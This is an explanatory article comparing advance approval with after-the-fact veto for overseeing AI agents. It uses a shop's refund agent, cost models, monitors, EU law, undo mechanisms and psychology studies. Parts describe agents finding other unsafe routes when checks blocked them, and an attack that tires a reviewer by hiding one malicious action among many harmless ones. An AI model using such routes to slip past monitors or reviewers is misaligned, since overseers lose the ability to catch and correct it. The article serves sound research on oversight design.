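# Approving in advance or vetoing afterwards: two ways for humans to oversee AI

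## What approval in advance and veto afterwards mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person has some power to permit, stop or correct what an AI system does. Under advance approval (also called *ex ante*), the system does nothing until the person has agreed to a rule, a plan or an action. Under a later veto (*ex post*), the system produces its output or acts first, and the person may then reject, stop or reverse what it did. Whoever approves in advance has to predict what will go wrong, while whoever holds a veto has to notice errors that have already happened. The person who approves, vetoes or rates is called the overseer, and sometimes a second AI model takes that role.

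The choice between the two has become pressing as agents have spread. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. A chatbot's bad answer does harm mostly when somebody acts on it, whereas an agent acts by itself. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as more than its model. The model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and credentials and runs the checks. The agent's actions change an environment outside the harness, under authority delegated by a person or institution. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) also places an agent's constraints and control points in the harness. An overseer can therefore step in reliably only where someone has built the harness to pause or to keep a record.

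### Five places to step into a refund

Suppose a small online shop hands its refund requests to an AI agent. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the £84 back. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the shop's returns policy, refunds the money through a payment service and emails the customer. The shop's owner can step in at five points.

The earliest decision comes before the customer has written. The owner sets a standing rule, made once before the work begins, that a kind of action is always allowed, never allowed or to be asked about. For example, refunds below £50 always go through, refunds to a card other than the one used to pay never do, and the agent has to ask about everything else.

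The owner can also approve a plan. Each morning the agent sorts the night's forty requests and writes out how it will handle them: refund items that arrived broken, offer replacements for late parcels, and refuse anything older than thirty days. The owner reads the plan and approves or amends it.

A permission prompt is a request to allow one concrete action just before it runs. The kettle costs more than £50, so a window appears with the amount, the order number, the card and two buttons. On a busy day the owner might see thirty such windows, and she will probably read the thirtieth less carefully than the first. This decline in scrutiny is called approval fatigue.

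The shop could also let the agent do all the work but delay its effects. The agent would leave forty draft emails and a payment file, and nothing would go out until the owner had looked through them. Finished work that has not yet taken effect is called staged output.

The log, a list of what the agent did, comes last. The owner reads it in the evening, after the agent has moved the money and sent the emails. The log shows whether a payment bounced, but if the £84 went to someone who never bought a kettle, the entry may look exactly like a correct one. This is a silent defect, an error in finished work that gives no visible sign of failure, and anyone who relies on a veto will find it hard to catch.

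### Three questions behind the two labels

Sorting these five points into "before" and "after" requires saying before or after what. The agent forms a plan, prepares an action, takes it, and the action has consequences, so a check can come after one of these and before the next. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for checking agents' plans, sorts the methods by when the check happens: pre-execution, runtime or post-hoc. That helps with timing, but the labels "approval" and "veto" also carry assumptions about two other matters, so it helps to separate all three.

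These forms of oversight differ partly in what the overseer can see. With a standing rule or a plan, she sees a forecast of what the AI will do. With a permission prompt, she sees a specific action but not its result. With staged output or a log, she sees a result, and a log may also show the first consequences, such as an angry reply.

The two methods also differ in what happens when the owner doesn't respond. If she is asleep, ill or behind with her messages, work stops under advance approval but continues under a later veto. Standing rules are hard to classify in this respect. Nothing goes ahead until the owner has set one, but once she has approved refunds below £50, every such refund goes through without her input. A single advance approval therefore leaves her with only a veto over individual cases.

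Reversibility is the share of an action's harm that can still be undone when a veto arrives. If the shop recovers £60 of a mistaken £84 payment, reversibility is roughly 70 percent, counting only the money. The email sent with the payment stays in the customer's inbox. Some harm also never appears in the owner's accounts. Zhu and Cai distinguish the people an agent affects from the person who delegates to it. A customer whose honest claim the agent refused, for example, has no veto, and the owner may learn of the mistake only if she complains.

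| Point | What the owner can see | What her silence does | What a "no" can still prevent or undo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing rule | A forecast about a kind of refund | Stops the work until she sets a rule; afterwards lets matching refunds through | All the harm |
| Plan | A forecast about this morning's requests | Stops the work | All the harm |
| Permission prompt | One concrete payment | Stops that payment | That payment, but none of the earlier ones |
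| Staged output | The finished emails and payment file | Stops the release, unless the shop has set a time for automatic release | All the harm from the batch |
| Log | Completed payments, perhaps some complaints | Lets the results stand | Whatever the shop can recover |

The permission prompt is the row that people most easily misread. It is early relative to the effect, since no money has moved, but late relative to the plan. The agent has already read the complaint, accepted the photograph of the crack and decided on a refund when a replacement might have been enough. The owner sees an amount and a card number. If she refuses, she stops that payment but doesn't change the reasoning behind it, so the agent may still issue store credit for the same bad claim.

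There is some evidence that this happens. Dantas and colleagues report a study on τ-bench, a test in which agents carry out service transactions through tools. Automatic checks blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of the gap should not carry much weight, because this is a single study, as the survey stresses, and it tested software rather than shop owners.

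A harmful plan can also consist of harmless-looking steps. *Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 post on a European Commission discussion forum that also promotes an oversight tool, describes an agent with permission to read, export and delete data. Each call looks innocent alone, but in sequence they amount to theft. For the shop, the equivalent would be looking up an order, changing the card on file and paying a refund. The post concludes that oversight has to follow the stream of actions as the agent takes them. A commenter there, Remy Wehrung, objected that the more basic question is why anyone granted those permissions together. Wehrung wants a better standing rule, while the post recommends a better check at runtime. These belong to different rows of the table, and a shop could sensibly have both.

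Staged output is awkward in another way, because the owner inspects a result, as she would in the log before a veto, but nothing takes effect until she agrees, as with an approval. She can also compare items. Three refunds to one address stand out in a list of forty, but she might approve each one if prompted separately, hours apart. Her task is to detect problems while all of the harm is still avoidable. She cannot see anything that depends on release, such as whether the customer will dispute the amount. Some work is also hard to stage. If the agent negotiates with a customer over live chat, each message takes effect when it is sent, and the next one depends on the reply.

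How much these differences matter depends on the cost of checking, the cost of waiting and the means of undoing a mistake.

### Levels of automation, consent and exception

Engineers studied these questions long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. Their report introduced the "levels of automation", a ten-step scale from a human who does everything to a machine that works without a human. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, gives a shorter version with nine steps. In the first four, the computer offers at most suggestions. At the fifth, it carries out its recommendation if the human approves. At the sixth, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. At the seventh, it acts and has to inform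 the human. At the eighth, it informs the human only on request, and at the ninth, it ignores the human.

On this scale, a permission prompt for the refund agent is level five. A payment file that goes out at six o'clock unless the owner objects is level six. An evening log emailed to her is level seven, and one she has to go and look for is level eight.

The scale combines different kinds of change, though, and leaves out how much the person can see. Silence blocks the action at level five but allows it at level six, and at level seven the action has already taken effect before the person can respond. A prompt showing only a card number and one showing the whole case file both count as level five. Shneiderman (2020) objected to the single line on related grounds and proposed separate dimensions for the degree of automation and the degree of human control, with the aim of scoring high on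 both. A shop whose agent prepares every refund but releases none without the owner comes close to that. Zhu and Cai make a similar complaint about ranking AI agents on one scale of autonomy, since a weak model can have broad credentials and a strong one can have none.

Aviation distinguishes two arrangements by what the automation does when the pilot says nothing. Under *management by consent*, the automation works towards goals that the pilot has set but needs the pilot's agreement before it starts a new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. The Airbus A320, for instance, will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enables it. Under *management by exception*, the automation does everything the flight requires unless the pilot objects. A modern flight management system can fly almost a whole route this way. Management by consent keeps pilots aware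 of what the aircraft is about to do, provided that they understand what they are agreeing to and don't agree by reflex. Management by exception reduces the pilot's workload but also their involvement in the flight, which makes it harder for them to notice that something is wrong.

### Monitors, debate and RLHF

Three techniques from AI research also count as oversight, although none of them looks much like a shop owner with two buttons.

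A monitor is a model or program that reads an agent's actions or written reasoning and flags or blocks some of them. In the shop, a second AI model might read each refund before payment and hold back the suspicious ones. It has concrete actions to check, and if it also reads the agent's reasoning, it has something like a forecast as well. Most monitors work like a veto, since a refund goes through unless the monitor intervenes. A monitor that blocks payments still acts before the effect, when there is nothing to undo, while one that reads yesterday's log acts afterwards, like the owner in the evening. If refunds stop when the monitor crashes, the shop in fact runs on advance approval.

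The detection rate of a monitor or human overseer is the share of harmful or faulty items it catches. A false alarm is the rejection of an acceptable item. Judging how well an overseer does takes both measures, since one who rejected every refund would catch all the bad ones but also reject all the acceptable ones.

In debate, two AI models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, who decides between them. One might argue that the kettle cracked in transit and the other that the customer dropped it. The arguments can concern a plan, a proposed payment or a finished piece of work, so debate can be used for approval in advance or a veto afterwards. It helps an overseer see more at whichever point she steps in. If the agent waits for the verdict, the work stops until the judge answers, and there is nothing yet to undo. A debate about yesterday's refunds works as a veto and has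 all the limits of one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Typically a labeller reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The label comes after the output but usually before its consequences. A labeller comparing two draft replies to the kettle customer can judge tone and apparent fairness, but does not know whether the customer will come back to the shop or turn out to be a fraudster. Such a rating is foresight feedback, because the labeller has to imagine the consequences. Hindsight feedback is a rating the labeller gives after seeing the consequences, real or simulated.

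RLHF is the exception on the other two distinctions. A labeller's silence neither stops nor releases anything; the unrated answer just adds nothing to the training. A low rating can't recall an email that has already gone out, but it changes what the model tends to write next time, and developers can change that again with further training. A label's effect is therefore more like that of a standing rule than a veto, except that the model infers the unwritten rule from thousands of examples.

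### Both logics in the EU AI Act

European law requires vetoes for high-risk AI systems and, for remote biometric identification, approval in advance as well. The rules are in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which probably wouldn't cover a shop's refund agent. According to the official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge of a high-risk system must be able to veto its output by disregarding, overriding or reversing it, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. With remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. A wide exception lifts this two-person rule in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum wherever EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Article 14 does not apply yet. Under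 the amendments of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by certain product-safety laws. For some of those products, the Commission may limit the requirement where product law already gives equivalent protection. Inspectors will then have to judge whether oversight is "effective". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to set clear standards for that, or even for when an overseer has recognised her own tendency to over-rely on the system.

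## When an early check or a late veto should prevent more harm

Someone who checks late usually sees more but can prevent less harm. A small model, with numbers that are all invented, illustrates this trade-off.

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful and H the harm it does if it is. Without oversight, the expected harm is pH. Advance approval with a detection rate of a reduces this to pH(1 − a). A later veto has a detection rate of v, but the overseer can then undo only a share r of the harm, so the expected harm is pH(1 − rv). If both methods cost the same to run and raise the same number of false alarms, the veto is better exactly when rv > a.

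Suppose that, on average, two of the online shop's forty refund requests a night are bad and each costs the shop £50, so pH is £100 a night. The owner catches 30 percent of the bad refunds if she has to approve each refund beforehand (a = 0.3) and 60 percent if she reads the log afterwards (v = 0.6). The table shows the expected remaining harm in pounds per night. The last column assumes that she does both and that the two checks miss bad refunds independently.

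| Reversibility r | Advance approval | Later veto | Both in sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (staged output) | 70 | 40 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 46 | 32.2 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 70 | 49 |
| 0.2 | 70 | 88 | 61.6 |

The break-even value of r is a/v, here 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If the owner noticed three times as many errors as she could predict, the veto would do better whenever the shop could recover more than a third of the harm. If she noticed only as many as she could predict, the veto could never do better, because r cannot exceed 1.

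Evidence builds up as an agent works, which is some reason to expect v to be larger than a. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. But in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it, so the presence of evidence doesn't guarantee a high v. Laboratory experiments can measure how well people predict and notice errors.

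Staged output sets r to 1, and it leaves £40 if the owner spots as many bad refunds in the payment file as she would in the log. She may spot fewer, because no customer has complained yet. Even so, staging prevents more harm than a log with r = 0.9 as long as she catches more than 54 percent of the bad refunds.

### Two checks on the same refund

At r = 0.9, the two checks together leave £32.20 of the £100. Approval stops £30, checking the log catches 60 percent of the remaining £70, and the shop recovers nine-tenths of that £42.

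The assumption that misses are independent is probably too optimistic. Suppose the owner would also have spotted every refund she catches at the prompt in the log. The log then adds only £30 of new catches, of which the shop recovers £27. The remaining harm is £43, just £3 less than with the log alone.

Overlap of this kind is likely when the same person checks the same photograph of a kettle twice. If she doesn't know about a particular type of fraud, she will miss it both times, and having approved a refund in the morning, she has a reason to trust it in the evening. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) lists the same problem as a risk in software when an agent and the program that validates its work share a model, context or source of evidence.

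The two checks can also catch fewer of the same bad refunds than chance would predict. If the log caught only bad refunds that the prompt had missed, the two checks together would leave £16. A second check is therefore most useful when a different person does it or when it uses different evidence, such as the customer's bank details instead of the photograph.

### False alarms, waiting and an absent owner

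The condition rv > a leaves out every other cost. With those included, the veto does better when pH(rv − a) is larger than the extra cost of running it. At r = 0.9, pH(rv − a) is only £24 a night.

False alarms alone could erase the veto's lead. Suppose the owner wrongly rejects one in ten of the 38 good requests under either method. Refusing an honest customer at the prompt might cost £5 in goodwill, or £19 a night. Taking money back from a customer who has already received it might cost £12, or £45.60 a night, and the extra £26.60 would be enough to cancel the lead.

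Waiting hurts both methods. Under advance approval, honest customers wait for the owner. Under a later veto, r tends to fall until someone checks. If r starts at 0.9 and drops by 0.1 an hour, the veto prevents more harm than advance approval for only four hours. In their paper *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generally favour checking afterwards, but they warn that slow feedback lets a system build further changes on top of a mistake.

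A late veto also wastes work. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the typical error entered 18 percent of the way through, and the median gap before it became visible was another 67 percent of the run. An overseer who waits for the visible symptom throws away most of what the agent did. An early check would not have saved all of that work, because the errors began in scoping or planning the task in 37 of the 95 runs, but in carrying out a step in 34. The researchers had an AI model annotate the runs. They looked only at failures, so the study cannot show how many good runs an early check would have interrupted.

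If the owner never reads half of the logs, the veto's detection rate falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the expected harm at r = 0.9 rises from £46 to £73. Under advance approval, her absence only delays the good refunds. A shop may be able to tolerate that delay, but waiting for approval would be a bad default for an agent that handles urgent requests, where doing nothing is itself harmful. The model would then need a separate term for the harm of not acting.

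### GoEx: undo and damage confinement

Patil and colleagues make the fullest case for acting first and checking later. They built a runtime, a program that carries out the actions a language model proposes. They argue for "post-facto validation", in which a person judges the result of an action after it has run instead of reading the proposed code beforehand. They think results are much easier to judge than code, which is notoriously hard to understand. In the model's terms, they expect v to be well above a. They argue for this but don't measure it, and they concede that there are exceptions. It is probably better to taste a cake than to check its recipe, but with an audit report one might prefer to check the process.

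The proposal depends on two things. One is the ability to undo actions, which raises r. When the agent calls an outside service, the runtime checks a table for a call that reverses it. If the table has none, the language model writes one and the runtime records whether it worked, on the principle that the model may be wrong at most once. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves.

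For databases, the user can choose between two kinds of undo. The model can write a reverse operation, which the runtime tries out on a simplified copy of the database, or the database can hold the change open until the user commits it or rolls it back. The second method is slower but reliable, and it amounts to staged output. Patil and colleagues also want online services to offer "dry runs" that show the user an action's result before it takes effect.

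The other support is damage confinement, which is for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. The user limits what the agent can reach, for example by letting it read email but not send it, or by giving it the credentials for a chat service but not for the bank. This lowers H.

A lower H narrows the gap between approval and veto but doesn't change which prevents more harm, because H appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. At r = 0.2, the veto leaves the shop £18 a night worse off than approval. If confinement cuts all harm to a tenth, the gap falls to £1.80, and the owner might gladly pay that to avoid forty prompts. But confinement is itself a standing rule that someone must set in advance, so where undo fails, the case for a veto depends on that rule.

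### Undoing a command and undoing its consequence

Reversing a command does not always reverse its effects. Patil and colleagues give deleting a sent Slack message as an example of undo, but someone may already have read it. Shi and DiFranzo want developers to describe undo "at the level of consequence, not only command execution". They point out that reverting a file does not retract a software release. Where recovery is impossible, they would strengthen the check before the action, because a confirmation that appears after the payment or message has been sent comes too late.

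*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever undoes the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The shop's log meets at most the first requirement. A refund to a stranger's card fails the other two, because the shop needs the bank's cooperation to reverse it and the stranger has the money.

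Undoing an action can also do damage. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy of a file wiped out what another person had written since the copy was made. Removing a database table that the agent had created left the database looking just as it had before the agent acted, but also erased a row added later. A merge that compared the versions kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. In the small model, a careless undo of this sort could make r negative.

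Waghmare and Sufi's classification of 536 tools that agents can call gives some indication of how often r is low. Of the 203 tools that change something, they put 115 in their least reversible class, which includes any tool meant to deliver content to outsiders. The labels are drafts and don't measure how often agents use each tool. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI help, only 75 stayed the same, while 67 moved towards less reversible and six towards more reversible.

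Developers can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but they can restore the outside world only in part, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes. A sent email can be followed by a correction, and a booked ticket can be cancelled for a fee. Even a clean restart of the agent often doesn't help. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs, but that in 56 the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found that rollback was the rarest capability among them, and that even fewer could reverse their effects on the outside world.

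Together, these points weaken the case for a general late veto more than the case for staging. An r of 0.9 is plausible for a private file with a saved copy but looks optimistic for messages, payments to strangers and published data.

### A reviewer who tires

The model has so far treated a as fixed, which ignores approval fatigue. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates what follows. A software guard gives each proposed action a risk score. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the guard escalates the others, meaning that it sends them to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on the number n of reviews so far:

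reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25, reliability falls to 60 percent after 45 reviews and reaches the floor after 65.

Escalating more actions means the guard lets fewer dangerous ones through on its own, but it also makes the reviewer more tired for later reviews. Turan tested this tradeoff on 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. With a reviewer capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64 percent, the best share at that capacity, let 42 percent through. The best share was also 64 percent at a capacity of 10, and 72 percent at a capacity of 50.

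In the simulation, escalation remained useful after the reviewer reached capacity. Escalating 64% of the 125 actions meant 80 reviews, far beyond the capacity of 25. For many of these actions, a tired reviewer was still better than none, because two-thirds of the set were dangerous and the guard was poor at telling which.

The next review is worth having only if the chance that the action is dangerous, times the reviewer's current reliability, exceeds the expected number of later dangerous actions that the reviewer will miss as a result. Suppose reliability is 60 percent and ten dangerous actions are still to come in the queue. If one more review lowers reliability by two percentage points for each of them, the reviewer will catch 0.2 fewer on average. The guard should then escalate the action only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being dangerous.

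An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, a cautious guard escalated 88 percent of routine actions. After 50 harmless actions, the reviewer had seen 44 of them, 19 over capacity, and the attack succeeded about 40 percent of the time. A guard that escalated only 26 percent of routine actions resisted the attack until the attacker had sent roughly 100 harmless actions. After about 250, it did no better than the cautious guard.

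Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and was not observed in people. Only experiments can settle how fast real reviewers decline over a session. The simulation is also too generous to fresh reviewers, because real ones make mistakes even then. One author also judged which actions were "dangerous", and reviewers can disagree about what counts as a false alarm. When Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers, the cautious one called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87.

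A little outside evidence supports choosing what to escalate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which targeted escalation raised the detection rate by about 15 percent over blanket review, with false alarms held at 1 percent. But choosing well is difficult. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs through a guard that requests approval mainly when an action is hard to undo. It would have made 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. In a separate set of 29 successful attacks, the guard would have requested approval before the harmful action in all 29, compared with 18 for the simpler rule. The guard therefore gave better coverage in that test, but reviewing its requests would have been just as tiring.

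Fatigue also changes the break-even point between the two methods. If forty prompts tire the owner enough to lower her a from 0.3 to 0.2, the veto needs an r of only a third to prevent as much harm as advance approval. Reading logs is tiring too, but she can leave a log until she is rested, though waiting lowers r.

### Regulation in advance and liability afterwards

Lawyers and economists have a related choice in their own fields, between a state imposing safety rules before anyone gets hurt and letting victims sue afterwards. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four conditions that determine which works better. Sarel (2023), in *Restraining ChatGPT*, explains which option each condition supports and applies them to the makers of chatbots.

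The first factor is who knows more about the risk. If the people running a risky activity understand it better than the regulator does, liability is preferable, because it leaves the decision to them. The same reasoning applies to standing rules. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives a formal version of the theory, in which the regulator cannot see individual cases and has to set one standard for the average risk. That standard is too strict for some cases and too lax for others, as a £50 refund limit is for the shop's customers. But liability works by making the better-informed party pay for mistakes, and the agent, which may know more about a refund than the owner does, pays nothing.

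Regulation is preferable when the injurer couldn't pay for the full harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Victims often don't sue when the harm is spread thinly, appears late or is hard to trace. In the small model, the chance of a lawsuit corresponds to v, and the ability to pay corresponds roughly to r. In Shavell's model, a party that has a 60 percent chance of being sued and could pay for only a fifth of the harm takes care as if the harm were 12 percent of its true size. Similarly, a veto with v = 0.6 and r = 0.2 removes 12 percent of the harm. Silent defects and customers who never complain weaken a veto for the same reasons that untraceable harm weakens liability.

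Vetoes don't deter harm the way liability does. Liability prevents harm mainly because people expect to pay and so take care beforehand. A veto repairs some of the damage in one case, and it makes the agent more careful only if developers use the rejection to change its training or instructions. The companies that build and deploy agents do have money to lose, so Shavell's conditions apply to them almost unchanged. Sarel thinks that knowledge and administrative costs favour liability for chatbot makers, as does their ability to pay if they have enough money. The chance of escaping a lawsuit favours regulation.

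Liability usually has lower administrative costs than regulation, because courts get involved only after harm has occurred, while regulation burdens everybody. Reviewing an AI agent's actions afterwards has the same advantage only if complaints trigger the review. An owner who reads the whole log every evening spends time on all forty refunds, just as she would if the agent prompted her to approve each one.

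In Shavell's model, using both methods together is generally best unless liability deters very weakly or perfectly. The safety standard can then usually be lower than under regulation alone, because liability makes up for some of what the standard lets through. By analogy, an owner who reads her log reliably and can get most of the money back could raise the £50 limit. Sarel warns that a regulator that counts on lawsuits to deter people may stop doing its own job. Similarly, the owner may approve prompts without reading them because she expects to catch any mistakes in the evening.

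## Psychology experiments on predicting errors and noticing them

The shop owner's veto did well in the model largely because she noticed twice as many bad refunds in the log as she could predict at the prompt, but both figures were made up. Psychologists have measured something similar in real people by asking how sure they are of an answer, either before or after they give it, and checking each kind of confidence against the results.

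Confidence can be accurate in two senses. Suppose someone says she is 80 percent confident before every question and gets 80 percent of them right. She has no bias, meaning that she is neither overconfident nor underconfident. But she lacks what psychologists call sensitivity, the ability to pick out the wrong answers, because her confidence never varies. An overseer needs sensitivity more than freedom from bias, because her job is to find a few bad refunds among many good ones.

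Researchers commonly measure sensitivity in two ways. One is how often a randomly chosen right answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50 percent is chance. The other is how much the odds of a right answer rise with each step up the confidence scale.

### Confidence before and after an answer

Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, gave each of 97 volunteers 30 anagrams, with 20 seconds to work on each. A word then appeared for about a third of a second, and the volunteer had to say whether it was the solution. Half the time it was, and otherwise it differed from the solution by only one or two letters, regardless of order, as SENATOR differs from TOASTER. One group rated its confidence after answering, another after seeing the word but before answering, and a third before seeing the word. The scale had four steps, from guessing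 to very confident.

The researchers analyzed results from 86 people. Most of those they excluded had scored below 60 percent and might not have been trying to solve the anagrams. Among people who rated their confidence after answering, each step up the scale went with 88 percent higher odds of a right answer. The figure was about 49 percent for those who gave their rating after seeing the word but before answering, and 34 percent for those who gave it before seeing the word.

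The middle group is the most interesting for oversight because these people had all the information the task would give them but had not yet answered, which is roughly the position of someone looking at a permission prompt. Their disadvantage is also the least certain result. It was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.046), but a two-sided test would give about 0.09. Some of them may also have silently settled on an answer before rating it, which would shrink any real difference. The evidence of a disadvantage is much stronger for the group that had not seen the word (p = 0.003).

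All three groups had some idea of when they would be right, which makes sense because everyone had already spent 20 seconds on the anagram and knew whether a solution had come to mind.

In a visual task where people had nothing comparable to go on, their predictions of whether they would answer correctly were no better than chance. Fleming, Massoni and colleagues (2016), in *Metacognition about the past and future*, showed people two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds and asked which held more. Participants rated their confidence after each of 200 answers, and before every fifth trial they also predicted whether they would get it right. The experiment paid participants more for reporting their confidence honestly. Among the 39 people analysed, confidence ratings given after answering separated right answers from wrong ones much better than predictions did. The reported statistics imply a large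 gap, of about 0.9 standard deviations.

The design made this result almost inevitable. The researchers kept the difficulty constant, and participants got about 67 percent of the trials right throughout. Someone who understood this perfectly would have predicted the same success rate every time, and a constant prediction scores exactly 50 percent on sensitivity. Fleming and colleagues therefore added measures from the study of forecasting. One of these is calibration, on which a person does well if she is right about 80 percent of the time when she says "80 percent". Predictions were also worse on calibration, and constant difficulty doesn't explain that. Participants based their predictions on how confident they had felt over the last few trials, when they should have used their long-run record.

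In *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, Otomo and Kawachi (2026) asked whether people predict their performance more accurately over a longer stretch of work. Participants saw six striped patches for a fifth of a second and said whether a target with stronger contrast was among them. Each person did 300 trials on each of two days. On one day, they predicted their success over the next five trials and rated each answer afterwards. On the other, they predicted their success on each trial and rated their performance after every five.

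The researchers analysed 26 people and separated two questions that earlier work had often mixed: whether confident people do better than unconfident ones, and whether a given person does better when she feels more confident. On the second question, a rise of one standard deviation in confidence went with 82 percent higher odds of success when people rated a single answer afterwards, and 28 percent higher odds when they looked back over five. When people rated their confidence beforehand, the figures were 8 percent for one trial and 4 percent for five. Neither was distinguishable from zero, so predicting five trials together did not make the forecasts detectably informative.

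| Task | People analysed | Measure of sensitivity | After answering | Before answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anagrams | 86 | Rise in the odds of a right answer per step of confidence | 88% | 49% with the word already seen, 34% without |
| Dots | 39 | How often a right answer had more confidence than a wrong one | Above 50% | About 50% |
| Striped patches | 26 | Rise in the odds of a right answer per standard deviation of confidence | 82% for one trial, 28% for five | 8% for one trial, 4% for five, neither clearly above zero |

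The rows use different scales, so only the comparison within each row means much. It goes the same way each time.

In the comparison between people, participants with higher average confidence were more accurate in all four conditions of the patch experiment, including both kinds of prediction. An overseer might likewise know that one agent is generally more reliable than another without having any idea which of that agent's next forty actions will go wrong. That knowledge would be enough to choose an agent, or perhaps to set a standing rule, but not to answer a permission prompt.

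### Whether prediction is inherently weak

The results of the 2026 study fit two explanations equally well. One, which some researchers have drawn from results like these, is that people have an inherently limited ability to predict their own performance. The other, simpler explanation is that the participants had nothing to predict from, because they made their forecasts before the patches appeared and had no hint about which trials would be hard. Otomo and Kawachi did not vary how much people knew beforehand, and they say their results leave the source of the weakness open. A non-significant slope from 26 people is also compatible with a small but real ability to predict.

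The anagram experiment is a better test of whether prediction is inherently weaker, since one group had seen everything before it rated its confidence. It still found a disadvantage, but a marginal one. Fleming and colleagues argue against an inherent weakness by pointing out that people in memory research can make reliable forecasts about single items, such as whether they will later recognise an answer they cannot recall now. The evidence here is only three small experiments, but lack of information seems to explain more of the disadvantage than inherent weakness does.

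If people predict errors poorly because they lack information, a better plan or a fuller prompt can raise the detection rate of advance approval. Feedback might also help. In both visual experiments, participants weren't told during the main trials which answers were right, and their predictions followed their recent confidence more closely than their recent success. An owner who hears each week which of her approvals went wrong can learn from actual results instead of relying on her confidence.

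### Judging one's own answer and judging an agent

All three experiments asked people to judge themselves, whereas an overseer judges someone else's work, so much of the advantage of judging afterwards may not apply to overseers. In the dot experiment, people were more confident after quick answers and after right ones, so they were apparently drawing on their own sense of how the decision had gone. The shop owner has no such sense of the kettle refund, because the agent made the decision. She has only a log entry and perhaps the agent's explanation.

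The owner may also see evidence that no participant had. Participants who judged their answers afterwards did so before anyone revealed whether they were correct, whereas a log can contain a bounced payment or an angry reply. When approving in advance, she can read and question the agent's plan, while the people in the visual tasks predicted their success from a blank screen. Fleming and colleagues suggest that predicting one's own success can even help bring it about, since someone who expects to do well may concentrate harder, but the owner's optimism doesn't improve the agent's performance.

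Fleming and colleagues also describe an earlier study that asked about outside events, such as whether IBM's share price would rise next week or had risen last week. Judging such events is closer to oversight. The same people gave more accurate probabilities for the past than for the future, though some may have remembered the news. These studies give a modest reason to expect a higher detection rate from a later veto than from advance approval, but no basis for estimating the difference.

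### Pilots who had to consent

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied pilots using automation that needed their consent before it acted. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them instructions. Every descent contained a conflict that should have made the pilots refuse or step in, but they often missed it, especially under time pressure.

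*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) describes the two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong. For example, air traffic control might tell a crew to descend to an altitude higher than the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is sound, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or acts in a way the pilot doesn't want. Pilots were particularly bad at catching implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

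Olson (2001) gives an example in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers delete all the altitude limits already entered for the descent, on the assumption that the aircraft will now approach from another direction. If the new runway is the adjacent parallel one, air traffic control still expects the crew to respect those limits. Pilots often don't notice the deletion because they check whether the automation has done what they wanted and don't look for extra actions.

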